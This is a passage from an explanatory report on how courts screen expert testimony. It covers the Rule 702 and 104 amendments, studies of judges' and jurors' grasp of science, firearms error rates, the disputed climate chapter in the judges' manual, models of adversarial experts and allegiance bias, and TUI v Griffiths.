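*Engilis v. Monsanto*, another Roundup case before Judge Chhabria, is closer to *Hardeman*. The plaintiff's doctor had used differential diagnosis to blame the weedkiller for Peter Engilis's lymphoma. Chhabria excluded the opinion because the doctor had no reliable basis for ruling out obesity as the cause, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2025. It also held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony, rejecting the view that plaintiffs' lawyers had put to the committee.

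Hardeman's experts might be admitted even after the ruling. Chhabria had admitted them after calling the question very close, and under *Joiner* an appeal court would still defer to him. The amendment also left *Daubert* in place, so plaintiffs can still argue that cross-examination is the right remedy for shaky evidence once the judge has found it probably reliable.

The committee now proposes to write the standard of proof from Rule 702 into Rule 104 as well. When it amended Rule 702, some members worried that stating the standard in one rule would imply that it did not apply to the others. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that some people have since argued that every future amendment will have to repeat the standard. Under the proposal, Rule 104(a) would require the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence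 unless another rule provides otherwise. Rule 104(b) would cover all questions of relevance and ask only whether a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant.

The committee voted unanimously in May 2026 to recommend publishing the changes for public comment, but it held back a separate draft, Rule 707, on evidence produced by artificial intelligence. The change to Rule 104(a) would make it harder to argue that the 2023 amendment singled out expert witnesses for special suspicion. It would not alter what the party offering an expert has to prove, since Rule 702 already states the standard.

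## How well judges screen experts

Rule 702 depends on judges being able to tell reliable expert work from unreliable work, and Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted in *Daubert* that they could. Researchers have since questioned judges about the *Daubert* factors, given them hypothetical cases to decide, and counted their rulings.

### What judges know about scientific method

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly selected state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). Most understood peer review and general acceptance. Only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, meaning that some possible observation would show a theory to be wrong, and about as few understood error rates. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, a digest of later research, 91 per cent of the judges thought gatekeeping was an appropriate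 role for them, but only 52 per cent thought their education had prepared them for it.

A telephone interview is a harsh test because the judge cannot look anything up. Still, a judge who does not know what an error rate measures may not notice when a lawyer misdescribes one. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) cites other research in which judges had trouble understanding error rates and used them less than the other *Daubert* factors.

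### Can judges spot a flawed study?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes her experiments on judges. In one, published in 2000, she and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges to decide whether to admit an expert's testimony in an invented sexual harassment case. The expert, a social psychologist, wanted to testify about her own study of whether sexually suggestive material changes how men treat women at work.

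Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read about a version with one of three flaws:

- It had no control group, so nobody could compare men who had seen the material with men who had not.
- It had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.
- The experimenters could have influenced the men because they knew what result to expect.

Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published the study, and others read that none had. The judges admitted the flawed studies as often as the sound one, and very rarely mentioned the flaws when explaining their decisions.

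Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera ran a similar experiment, published in 2019, with 111 judges and 95 attorneys. A psychologist had tested a litigant's intelligence. In the sound version, she used a test that gives consistent scores and did not know what score to expect. In the second version, she knew what score to expect, and in the third, the test gave inconsistent scores. The judges rated the three versions as equally scientific and were equally willing to admit them. The attorneys gave the inconsistent test lower ratings but were no more likely to ask the judge to exclude it.

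These experiments were small. With about 37 judges reading each version, Chorn and Kovera would have missed a real 20-point difference in admission rates roughly half the time. The results show that judges do not reliably catch such flaws, but judges may still catch them occasionally. The Florida judges' written explanations are better evidence, because a judge who noticed a missing control group would have had good reason to mention it.

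The judges also worked alone from a written summary, whereas in court the opposing lawyer is supposed to point out the flaws. Kovera and two colleagues therefore gave attorneys the same harassment case in a study published in 2002. Ninety-five per cent said they would move to exclude the expert, whether the expert's research was sound or flawed, so a judge could not use the motion to tell good experts from bad ones. The attorneys rarely planned cross-examination questions about the design of the research, and they criticised the sound design as often as the flawed ones.

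Lawyers in real cases can ask their own expert what is wrong with the other side's work. In *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) surveyed federal civil trials in 1998 and found that experts testified for both sides in 73 per cent of them. In the rest, only one side's experts testified, and the judge may have had no specialist criticism to go on.

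### What changed after *Daubert*

Krafka and colleagues worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. The Center surveyed federal trial judges in 1991, two years before *Daubert*, and again in 1998, each time asking about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. Judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25 per cent of those trials in 1991 and 41 per cent in 1998. The share of judges who held pre-trial hearings on whether to admit experts rose from 51 to 77 per cent.

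About two-thirds of the judges replied in 1991 and half in 1998, so the samples may not be fully comparable. But the survey probably understates the change, because it covered only trials in which at least one expert testified. It missed cases that ended when the judge excluded the plaintiff's only expert.

The judges gave these reasons for limiting or excluding testimony in 1998, and could give more than one:

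| Reason | Share of trials with an exclusion |
|---|---|
| Testimony not relevant | 47% |
| Witness not qualified | 42% |
| Testimony would not help the factfinder | 40% |
| Unreliable facts or data | 22% |
| Unreliable principles or methods | 18% |
| Lack of general acceptance, peer review or testing | under 8% |
| Theory not falsifiable, or error rate unknown or too high | under 2% |

Judges were screening more experts, but mostly on grounds that existed before *Daubert*. Some may have avoided falsifiability and error rates because they did not understand them. But these factors also suit few of the people who testify. An economist who estimates an injured worker's lost wages, for example, has no theory for a judge to test. Medical and mental health specialists made up 43 per cent of the experts in these trials, and people from business, law and finance another 25 per cent. Fewer than 8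 per cent came from scientific fields such as chemistry and toxicology.

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill studied published federal opinions for RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001). According to *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a later survey of how judges handle experts, they found that the likelihood of reliability coming up was 68 to 71 per cent in the four years before *Daubert* and 76 to 89 per cent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find an expert unreliable. Dixon and Gill concluded that standards had tightened and that this had encouraged litigants to challenge more experts. Their evidence covers only opinions that judges chose to write and publish, and most rulings on experts do not lead to a published opinion.

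State courts allow a different comparison, because some adopted *Daubert* while others kept *Frye*. A company sued in state court by someone from another state can often remove the case, meaning transfer it to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter, they should remove more cases from states that use *Frye*, and fewer once a state adopts *Daubert*. Cheng and Yoon (2005) tested this in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, using court data that included New York, which kept *Frye*, and neighbouring Connecticut, which had adopted *Daubert*. They concluded that a state's choice of test makes no difference in tort cases (lawsuits over injuries and other civil wrongs).

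They suggest that *Daubert* mattered because it made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, whichever test they nominally applied. This fits the survey results, since federal judges were excluding more testimony while rarely citing the new factors. But removal is indirect evidence, because it reflects the expectations of defendants' lawyers, who may prefer federal court for its juries or its procedure. Other researchers have since found that adopting *Daubert* does change removal rates, so the question remains open.

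All these studies predate the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, and none can show whether judges excluded the right experts. That would take an independent measure of how often an expert's method gives wrong results. Few fields have such a measure, but firearms comparison does.

### Are prosecution experts screened less strictly?

Critics have long charged that judges apply Rule 702 more strictly to people who sue companies than to prosecutors. The law professor Michael Risinger reviewed published rulings in 2000 and found that civil defendants usually won when they challenged a plaintiff's expert as unreliable, while criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged the government's. Groscup (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, studied appeals in criminal cases and found that judges admitted experts at about the same rate after *Daubert* as before.

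Factors other than favouritism could explain this difference. A plaintiff's expert often makes a new claim about a particular chemical, while a fingerprint examiner uses a method that courts have accepted for decades. A company can sometimes end a lawsuit by having one expert excluded, so it has good reason to spend heavily on the attempt. A criminal defendant with a court-appointed lawyer may have no money to hire anyone who can criticise a crime laboratory's work.

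Firearms comparison is a good test of the charge because its accuracy has been measured. Manufacturing tools leave tiny irregularities in a gun barrel, which scratch each bullet fired through it. An examiner fires test bullets from a suspect's gun and compares them under a microscope with the bullet from the crime scene. If the marks agree well enough, the examiner declares a match. No rule sets how many marks must agree, so the examiner has to judge.

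In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published the review that Eric Lander was leading when he phoned Capra. It held that the only way to validate a method based on judgement is to give examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. For firearms it found only one suitably designed study, which the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre in Iowa, had run in 2014 with 218 examiners. The study used cartridge cases, the metal shells that a gun leaves behind and also marks when it fires. The examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, with these results:

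- 1,421 correct exclusions
- 735 answers of "inconclusive"
- 22 false matches

The error rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers. Counting them as correct gives a false match rate of 22 ÷ 2,178, or 1.0 per cent. PCAST left them out, which gives 22 ÷ 1,443, or 1.5 per cent, and calculated that the true rate could be as high as 2.2 per cent. Some critics would count them all as mistakes, which raises the total to 35 per cent. That seems too harsh, since an examiner who cannot decide has not implicated anyone. But 1.0 per cent is too generous, because examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, and may decline less often in real cases. Error rates also varied widely between examiners, and five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false matches.

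These figures make a match strong but not conclusive evidence. Examiners in the study nearly always recognised cartridge cases from the same gun, so a match was about 100 times as likely when the gun was the source as when it was not. If other evidence gives a 1 in 20 chance that a cartridge case came from the suspect's gun, a match raises that chance to about 84 per cent. An examiner who tells jurors that the cartridge case came from this gun is claiming much more than that.

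PCAST concluded that a single study was not enough to establish the method, and that judges who admitted it anyway should make sure jurors heard the error rate. The Department of Justice did not adopt the recommendation. The Ames Laboratory and the FBI then ran a larger study that included bullets, in which false matches stayed below 1 per cent. But when examiners unknowingly re-examined the same bullets from different guns, they reached the same conclusion only about two-thirds of the time, and a different examiner agreed with the first less than a third of the time. Because false matches were rare, nearly all this disagreement was over whether to exclude a gun or call the comparison inconclusive.

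Maryland's highest court considered these studies in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A trial judge had let an examiner tell jurors, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from Kobina Abruquah's gun. The justices ruled four to three that this was an error and ordered a new trial. They held that the studies could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but not testimony that the gun had fired them. The dissenters would have left the matter to the trial judge and to cross-examination.

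The majority applied the "analytical gap" reasoning from *Joiner* to a prosecution expert, as the Supreme Court had applied it to an injured electrician's expert. In 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further in *State v. Adams*, holding that prosecutors had not shown the firearms comparison method to be scientifically valid. Most courts still admit firearms comparison, but they often limit how certain the examiner may sound.

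The charge of a double standard is therefore partly right. For decades, judges admitted firearms examiners whose accuracy no one had properly measured, and let them claim certainty, while civil judges were rejecting plaintiffs' experts for going beyond their data. But excluding the examiners altogether would now be hard to defend, because a method with a false match rate of 1 or 2 per cent has better support than the Bendectin experts could offer for theirs.

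One reason for the leniency may be that crime laboratories are respected. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites work by de Roo and colleagues in which prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports and were less critical of those from well-known laboratories. Some judges do ask the right questions. One, quoted in *Up to the Courts*, remembers asking a forensic expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

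### The judges' science manual

Chorn and Kovera recommend teaching judges about scientific evidence through courses or manuals, although they did not test whether this improves rulings. Federal judges' main guide is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. More than 1,700 opinions cite it, according to Goldberg and Appel's *Judicial Science Manual Under Fire* (2026). Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos (2026), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that she read the manual to add to what the lawyers told her, and sometimes to replace it.

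Nobody can cross-examine a chapter that a judge reads in private, so both sides need to be able to trust its authors. The fourth edition included a chapter of more than 80 pages on climate science. Part of it covered attribution, which means estimating how much human emissions contributed to a particular heatwave or storm. Attribution is a central issue in about two dozen lawsuits seeking damages from fossil fuel companies.

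On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter. On 6 February its director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that the Center had omitted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website.

The attorneys general complained that Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, had not consulted scientists who disagreed with them, such as those behind a 2025 Department of Energy report that played down the effects of climate change. This objection is weak. Other scientists have criticised that report extensively, and David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not have to include the vaccine's opponents. The American Institute of Biological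 Sciences and several other scientific bodies said in a joint statement on the institute's website that the chapter reflected the conclusions of decades of research.

The objection about who wrote the chapter is stronger. Wentz and Horton are both affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and they drew heavily on a 2020 article they had written with the center's director, Michael Burger. Burger also works with the law firm that has brought most of the climate lawsuits. Goldberg and Appel, whose own firm defends companies, argue that a neutral manual should explain how to test scientific claims without favouring one side's theory. Wentz and Horton replied in February that outside scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter under the same standards as the others (statement quoted in Mogensen, 2026, *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from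 judge's manual*).

Emails published on 30 September in a House Judiciary Committee staff report have strengthened the complaint. Pielke (2026), a critic of the chapter, quotes them at length in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*. In December 2022 the National Academies invited Burger to write it and suggested that he base it on the 2020 article. In March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center told him that the committee overseeing the manual thought it inadvisable for him to write the chapter because of his litigation work. It asked Wentz and Horton to continue, and warned them that bias towards legal positions might creep into the discussion of attribution. Burger agreed to step down as an author but went on contributing, in his own words, "behind the scenes".

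If the emails are complete, the committee saw the conflict of interest and failed to remove it. That is a good reason to have somebody else write the attribution section, but not to deprive judges of the same chapter's explanation of the greenhouse effect, which is not in serious scientific dispute.

In July President Trump called the chapter biased and fraudulent and ordered officials to examine the National Academies' federal funding. On 7 August the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the Academy produced the chapter, and the Academy took the chapter down until the review ends. The reviewers will not assess whether climate science is valid. The timing makes it hard to know how much the Academy was responding to the evidence and how much to the threat to its funding.

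Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that a spokesperson expected the review to finish by the autumn. No result was public by early December 2026. Judges can still read the chapter in copies they received before the Center removed it, or on the Internet Archive.

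## Opposing experts: what a contest reveals and what it hides

Because judges miss many flaws in expert work, courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to find them. This assumes that each party has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and the means to do it. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a contest between interested parties brings out the truth, and trials often don't meet them.

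### Why a contest might work

Suppose the concrete supplier in the garage case has drilled ten cores. Its lawyers can leave a core out, but they cannot falsify a result, because the owner could have the core tested again. The jurors know that there are ten cores and that the supplier wants to blame road salt. If the lawyers show only seven, the jurors should conclude that the other three point to the concrete mix, since the lawyers would have shown any that pointed to salt, so the supplier gains nothing by hiding them. Jurors who reason this way would learn what all ten cores show even if the owner presented no evidence.

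Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed this kind of disclosure to test the conventional belief that competition brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and sophisticated enough to ask why a party showed some facts and not others. Competition is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is less capable, but it can make up for their ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party then wants to show any fact the other wants to hide. In the garage case, the owner would present the three missing cores, and even trusting jurors would see all ten.

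The parties to a lawsuit over money have opposed interests, since whatever the owner wins the supplier loses. The other conditions are harder to meet. The owner must know about the missing cores or be able to pay for new ones, and the jurors must be able to verify what they are shown. They can verify a laboratory's record of the salt in a core, but not an engineer's opinion about how fast the salt moved.

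Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied advice that the listener cannot verify in *A Model of Expertise*. Their experts know the truth, but each wants a somewhat different decision from the one that would suit the listener. A single expert withholds a good deal of information. Adding a second expert can help only if the two are biased in opposite directions. This supports hearing both sides even on questions that jurors cannot check. But the experts in the model still care how far the decision is from the truth. Jurors learn nothing from witnesses who would support their clients regardless of the facts, even if both sides call one.

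### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

A contest may also encourage people to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two people who each search for one side's evidence can be easier to motivate than one person who searches for both.

In an invented example, an investigator who looks for evidence against the concrete mix has a 40 per cent chance of finding some, and the same chance when looking for evidence against the garage's drains. Evidence against only one of them decides the dispute, but evidence against both cancels out and leaves it unresolved. The employer cannot see how hard the investigator worked, so pays only if the dispute is decided.

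An investigator who searches for evidence on one side has a 40 per cent chance of being paid. Searching on both sides raises that only to 48 per cent, because finding evidence for both earns nothing. If each search costs the investigator $1,000 in time and effort, the second is worthwhile only for a reward of at least $12,500, and the employer will pay $6,000 on average. If the employer instead hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each only if his or her side wins, searching gives each advocate a 24 per cent chance of payment, which is the chance that one finds evidence and the other does not. A reward of about $4,200 is then enough, and the employer pays about $2,000 on average for the same two searches.

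The argument depends on paying people by results, so it applies better to the parties and their lawyers than to their expert witnesses, who normally charge for their time. A neutral expert who charges by the hour and takes pride in the work has no financial reason to skip the second search. An advocate has a strong reason to search, but none to report evidence that helps the other side. The model is a good reason to let both parties investigate, but not to take either party's expert at face value.

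### Jurors who do not allow for selection

Jurors may be less suspicious than the ideal audience for the supplier's cores. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts with a prejudice and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has selected what it presents. In the model, this jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

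Opposing experts can lead jurors to the right answer because the side with the truth in its favour can find helpful evidence more cheaply. Suppose a test costs $1,000, 75 per cent of all tests would indicate that the mix was at fault, and each side shows the jury only the tests that help it. The owner then pays about $1,333 for each helpful result and the supplier pays $4,000. If both have the same amount at stake, they have reason to spend about the same. With $40,000 each, the owner presents 30 results and the supplier presents 10. Jurors who count these results without allowing for the selection would still correctly conclude that 75 per cent of tests indicate a fault in the mix.

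A prejudice has the same effect as results the jurors think they have already seen. The side it favours has less reason to produce more results, so it stops sooner, and the totals, counting the prejudice, come out the same. If the prejudice is strong enough, the favoured side does not need to produce anything, and the jury's error goes uncorrected.

Unequal spending also breaks the result. If the supplier spends $120,000 and the owner still spends $40,000, each side presents 30 helpful results, and the jurors conclude that the tests are evenly split. In general:

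odds the jurors see = true odds × (owner's spending ÷ supplier's spending)

A company that faces thousands of similar claims has more at stake in each trial than the person suing it, so it has reason to spend more. Lawyers who represent many claimants can reduce the imbalance by sharing the cost of research across cases. A criminal defendant who cannot afford a lawyer rarely has anyone to share costs with.

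The model works only if the jurors can see how much evidence each side found. In the example, they can infer from the 30 results against 10 which side had the easier search. If the judge allowed each side only one result, the jurors would learn nothing from the numbers, and expert testimony is often close to that situation.

### Shopping for an expert

Lawyers can consult several experts and call only the one who agrees with their client. Suppose that 10 per cent of the engineers in a field would support the supplier. Ten engineers chosen at random would all refuse 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), so the supplier's lawyers would find at least one supporter 65 per cent of the time. If they asked 30, they would find one 96 per cent of the time. For a share *p* of the field and *n* experts asked:

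chance of finding at least one supporter = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the field that supports the party | 5 experts asked | 10 asked | 30 asked | 100 asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The owner's lawyers would probably need only one or two telephone calls to find support among the other 90 per cent, and the jurors would still see one engineer on each side. Suppose the jurors wonder whether the field is split 90 to 10 or evenly. If each side asked up to 30 engineers, the jurors would see one against one 96 per cent of the time with a 90 to 10 split and almost always with an even split. Seeing one against one should therefore raise their odds on an even split by only about 4 per cent.

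A calculation that assumes lawyers choose experts at random probably understates how easily they can find a supportive one, because they can read earlier testimony, ask colleagues and look through experts' advertisements. Searching helps much less when almost nobody in the field would support the lawyer's side. If only one expert in a hundred agreed, even 30 calls would usually fail to find one, and a judge might exclude that expert anyway.

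Lawyers' selection of witnesses can also exaggerate how far experts disagree. *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, an Oncology NEWS International report on a 1998 scientific meeting, describes an argument by Bernard Goldstein, who directed an institute of environmental health. He said that opinion on most scientific questions forms a bell curve, and that opposing lawyers look for witnesses at opposite ends of it. He wanted judges to consult neutral experts instead.

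Suppose engineers' estimates of how much of the garage's salt came from the mix form a bell curve centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. Two engineers picked at random would differ by about 11 points on average. If each side asked ten engineers and hired the one whose estimate helped it most, the two witnesses would differ by about 31 points, and if each side asked 30, by about 41. The midpoint would still be close to 50, so jurors who split the difference would do quite well. But if the owner's lawyers asked 30 engineers and the supplier's asked only five, the midpoint would move to about 54. Many disputes, such as whether a chemical caused a lymphoma, have no midpoint.

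Jurors who suspect that a party shopped around for a favorable expert could correct for this if they knew how many experts each side had asked, but they almost never know. American federal procedure generally lets a party keep private the opinions of experts it consulted but does not plan to call.

Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would accept work on capital cases from the defence, the prosecution or the court. Of the 206 who answered fully, 68 per cent would work for any of the three and 20 per cent for none. 9 per cent would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty,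 compared with 3.3 for those who would work for anyone.

The effect on the two sides' choice of experts was small. The defence could hire from 158 of these psychologists, whose average score was 3.2, and the prosecution from 140, whose average was 3.3. But lawyers choose individual experts, and a defence lawyer could find some of the strongest opponents of execution among the 18 psychologists open only to the defence.

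### Experts who drift towards their side

An expert's opinion may favour the client because the lawyer chose someone who already held it, or because the expert moved towards the client's side after being hired. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call the first a selection effect and the second an allegiance effect, also known as adversarial allegiance.

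It is hard to tell from real cases whether experts favour the side that hires them or each side hires experts who already lean its way. Some American states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they are likely to offend again, and each side may hire a psychologist to assess the risk. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) note that the state's experts had given much higher scores than the defence's experts on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a test in which a clinician rates traits such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The gap could have arisen because the state hired psychologists who habitually score high and the defence hired ones who habitually score low.

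Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to sides at random, so lawyers could not choose experts who already favoured their side. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk tests in return for some later paid work. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 experts came back and each talked for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The experts then scored what they believed were files from a large current case, for $400. In fact they were all scoring the same old files, and only four of them guessed this.

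On each of the three main files, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on the psychopathy checklist, on average, than the defence's experts did. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce in fewer than 3 per cent. Six points can decide whether an offender reaches 30, the usual threshold for calling someone psychopathic. The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

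The two groups' average scores differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert in about 73 per cent of pairs, rather than the 50 per cent expected if the groups did not differ. Not every expert showed a bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

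Because the experts were assigned at random and believed the work was real, the experiment is strong evidence that being hired can change an expert's judgement. It is weaker evidence of how large the change is in practice. Experts in real cases often spend months working with a legal team, which might increase their loyalty, but they also expect cross-examination, which might restrain it.

Later studies found weaker or less consistent effects. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists in children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old for either the prosecution or the defence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises the results, but its title states the opposite of the main finding. The experts planned testimony that favoured their own side only when the interview was fairly sound. When the officer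 had asked plainly leading questions, both sides' experts concentrated on the flaws. Their ratings of the interview's quality and the child's accuracy did not depend significantly on who had hired them.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that one research group induced allegiance to the hiring side with letters from the two sides, while a second group using the same letters did not. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assessed an allegation of child abuse for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. Participants' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between sides, but those working for the defence gave slightly more prominence to evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

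This experiment was less realistic than the one by Murrie and colleagues, because the participants knew they were in a study and more than half were still students. It was also smaller than planned, and the difference in credibility ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. It therefore does not show that allegiance is absent from such assessments. Together, the studies suggest that allegiance is real but varies, and is most likely where the evidence is ambiguous and the method leaves room for judgement, which is also where parties most need experts.

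Experts can also favour their side without changing any score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators who use a revised version of the Static-99. Evaluators convert a score into a likelihood of reoffending by comparing the offender with a reference group, which they have some freedom to choose. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that gave the lowest possible risk. Opposing experts could therefore agree on the score and still give jurors different estimates of the risk.

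Attempts to remove the bias have had little success. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) gave 580 scientists a probability problem about an invented burglary and hid from some of them which side had hired them. Those working for the prosecution, which the evidence favoured, made larger errors than those working for the defence, but scientists who did not know their side were no more accurate. Of the scientists who worked unaided, 88 per cent got the problem wrong, so most of the error had nothing to do with allegiance, and hiding the client could not have removed it. Otzipka and Volbert had some participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this did not significantly reduce the bias either.

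Experts' allegiance to the side that hired them is hard to expose in court because they are usually sincere. Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts knew about allegiance in general but often failed to see their own. Pacific Standard reports that when the two researchers sent participants their scores, older experts blamed younger ones and people in public service blamed those in private practice. A witness who honestly believes in the score shows no sign of lying, and a court cannot learn from a question about fees how many points to take off.

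### The expert nobody opposes

A court can learn nothing from a contest between experts if only one side has one. That was the case in about a quarter of the federal civil trials that Krafka and colleagues surveyed. It is probably more common in criminal trials, where police laboratories work mainly for the prosecution and many defendants cannot afford an expert, but there seems to be no reliable national count. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an interview study of people in the American criminal justice system, an academic says that forensic science is mostly a tool for prosecutors. The academic sees prosecutors as the most resistant to telling juries about its limits, and attributes this to the adversarial system, in which neither side willingly gives up something that strengthens its case.

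In England, the Supreme Court considered what a judge may do with an unopposed expert in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (Lord Hodge, 2023). Peter Griffiths went on a package holiday to a Turkish hotel in August 2014 and fell ill with a stomach infection two days after he arrived. He recovered somewhat, ate a little at a restaurant in the local town, fell ill again and went into hospital. He still had symptoms five years later and sued the travel company, TUI.

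His expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, concluded in a short report that contaminated food or drink at the hotel had probably caused the illness. TUI had a report on the cause from another microbiologist but chose not to use it. It sent Pennington written questions, as English procedure allows, but did not ask him to attend the trial. On the afternoon before the trial, its lawyer submitted a detailed criticism of his report. The judge accepted the criticism and dismissed the claim. She said, among other things, that Pennington had not explained why he ruled out a meal at Birmingham airport before the flight or a meal at the restaurant in the town as the source.

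A judge can notice that a report leaves out a meal without knowing any microbiology, but the omission may not have mattered. If Griffiths ate six meals at the hotel before he fell ill and one at the airport, and all seven were equally likely to be contaminated, the chance that a hotel meal was responsible would be 86 per cent. Pennington seems to have reasoned in a similar way, because he said in his written answers that he had considered how common the possible microbes were in Turkey and how long Griffiths had been at the hotel. If TUI's lawyer had questioned him in court, he could have explained the omission or admitted that he had overlooked the meal.

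The High Court held that the judge could reject an unopposed report only if it fell below minimum standards. The Court of Appeal restored her decision, reasoning that a court need not accept such a report automatically, according to Falcon Chambers' *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd [2023] UKSC 48*. In November 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously found for Griffiths, holding that his trial had been unfair and that the evidence showed the hotel's food or drink had probably made him ill.

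The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023) states the general rule for civil cases. A party that wants the judge to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must challenge it in cross-examination, so that the witness has a chance to explain and the judge can assess the answer. The rule is flexible, and the court listed seven situations in which a judge may relax it:

- The point is minor.
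- The evidence is so unbelievable that no explanation could help.
- The report states a conclusion without giving any reasons.
- The report contains an obvious mistake, such as a contradiction.
- Other evidence contradicts the facts on which the expert relied.
- The expert has already had a fair chance to answer the criticism, for instance in writing.
- The report breaks the procedural rules for expert reports.

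A layperson can recognise most of these defects, so the rule still lets judges reject an unopposed expert for reasons they understand. It discourages them from deciding without help that a specialist should have considered something else. American jurors have more freedom because they do not usually have to give reasons that an appeal court could examine.

The rule is fair to TUI, which had a microbiologist and could have cross-examined Pennington. It could be harder on a party that cannot afford an expert to tell its lawyer what to ask. The Supreme Court left some room for such cases by making the fairness of the whole trial the final test, but a judge can seldom tell whether a lawyer did not challenge an expert because there was nothing to criticise or because nobody on that side could see what was wrong.

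## How jurors weigh technical claims

Opposing experts help a court only if the factfinder can tell which criticisms are fair. Psychologists distinguish two ways jurors may react to criticism of an expert. Sensitive jurors end up believing sound testimony more than unsound testimony, while merely sceptical jurors believe all of it less.

To tell these reactions apart, researchers run mock trials in which volunteers play the jurors. They write two versions of an expert's testimony, one based on a sound study and the other on a flawed one, and assign volunteers to a version at random. Some volunteers also hear a challenge to the expert. Suppose each group has 100 people. These invented figures show how many in each group might believe the expert:

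| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 60 | 60 |
| After a challenge, sensitive jurors | 60 | 30 |
| After a challenge, merely sceptical jurors | 40 | 40 |

If half of all experts have sound studies, jurors who hear no challenge are right about the expert 50 per cent of the time. Sensitive jurors are right 65 per cent of the time, and sceptical jurors 50 per cent. If judges have already excluded most of the flawed work, so that 80 per cent of experts have sound studies, scepticism lowers accuracy from 56 to 44 per cent.

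Like treating every conflict between experts as a tie, scepticism also favours whichever side does not bear the burden of proof.

### One expert at a time

Many jurors know little about how research works. According to a 2024 National Science Foundation report that Hans cites, 60 per cent of American adults could say what a control group is for, and 50 per cent could recognise a scientific hypothesis.

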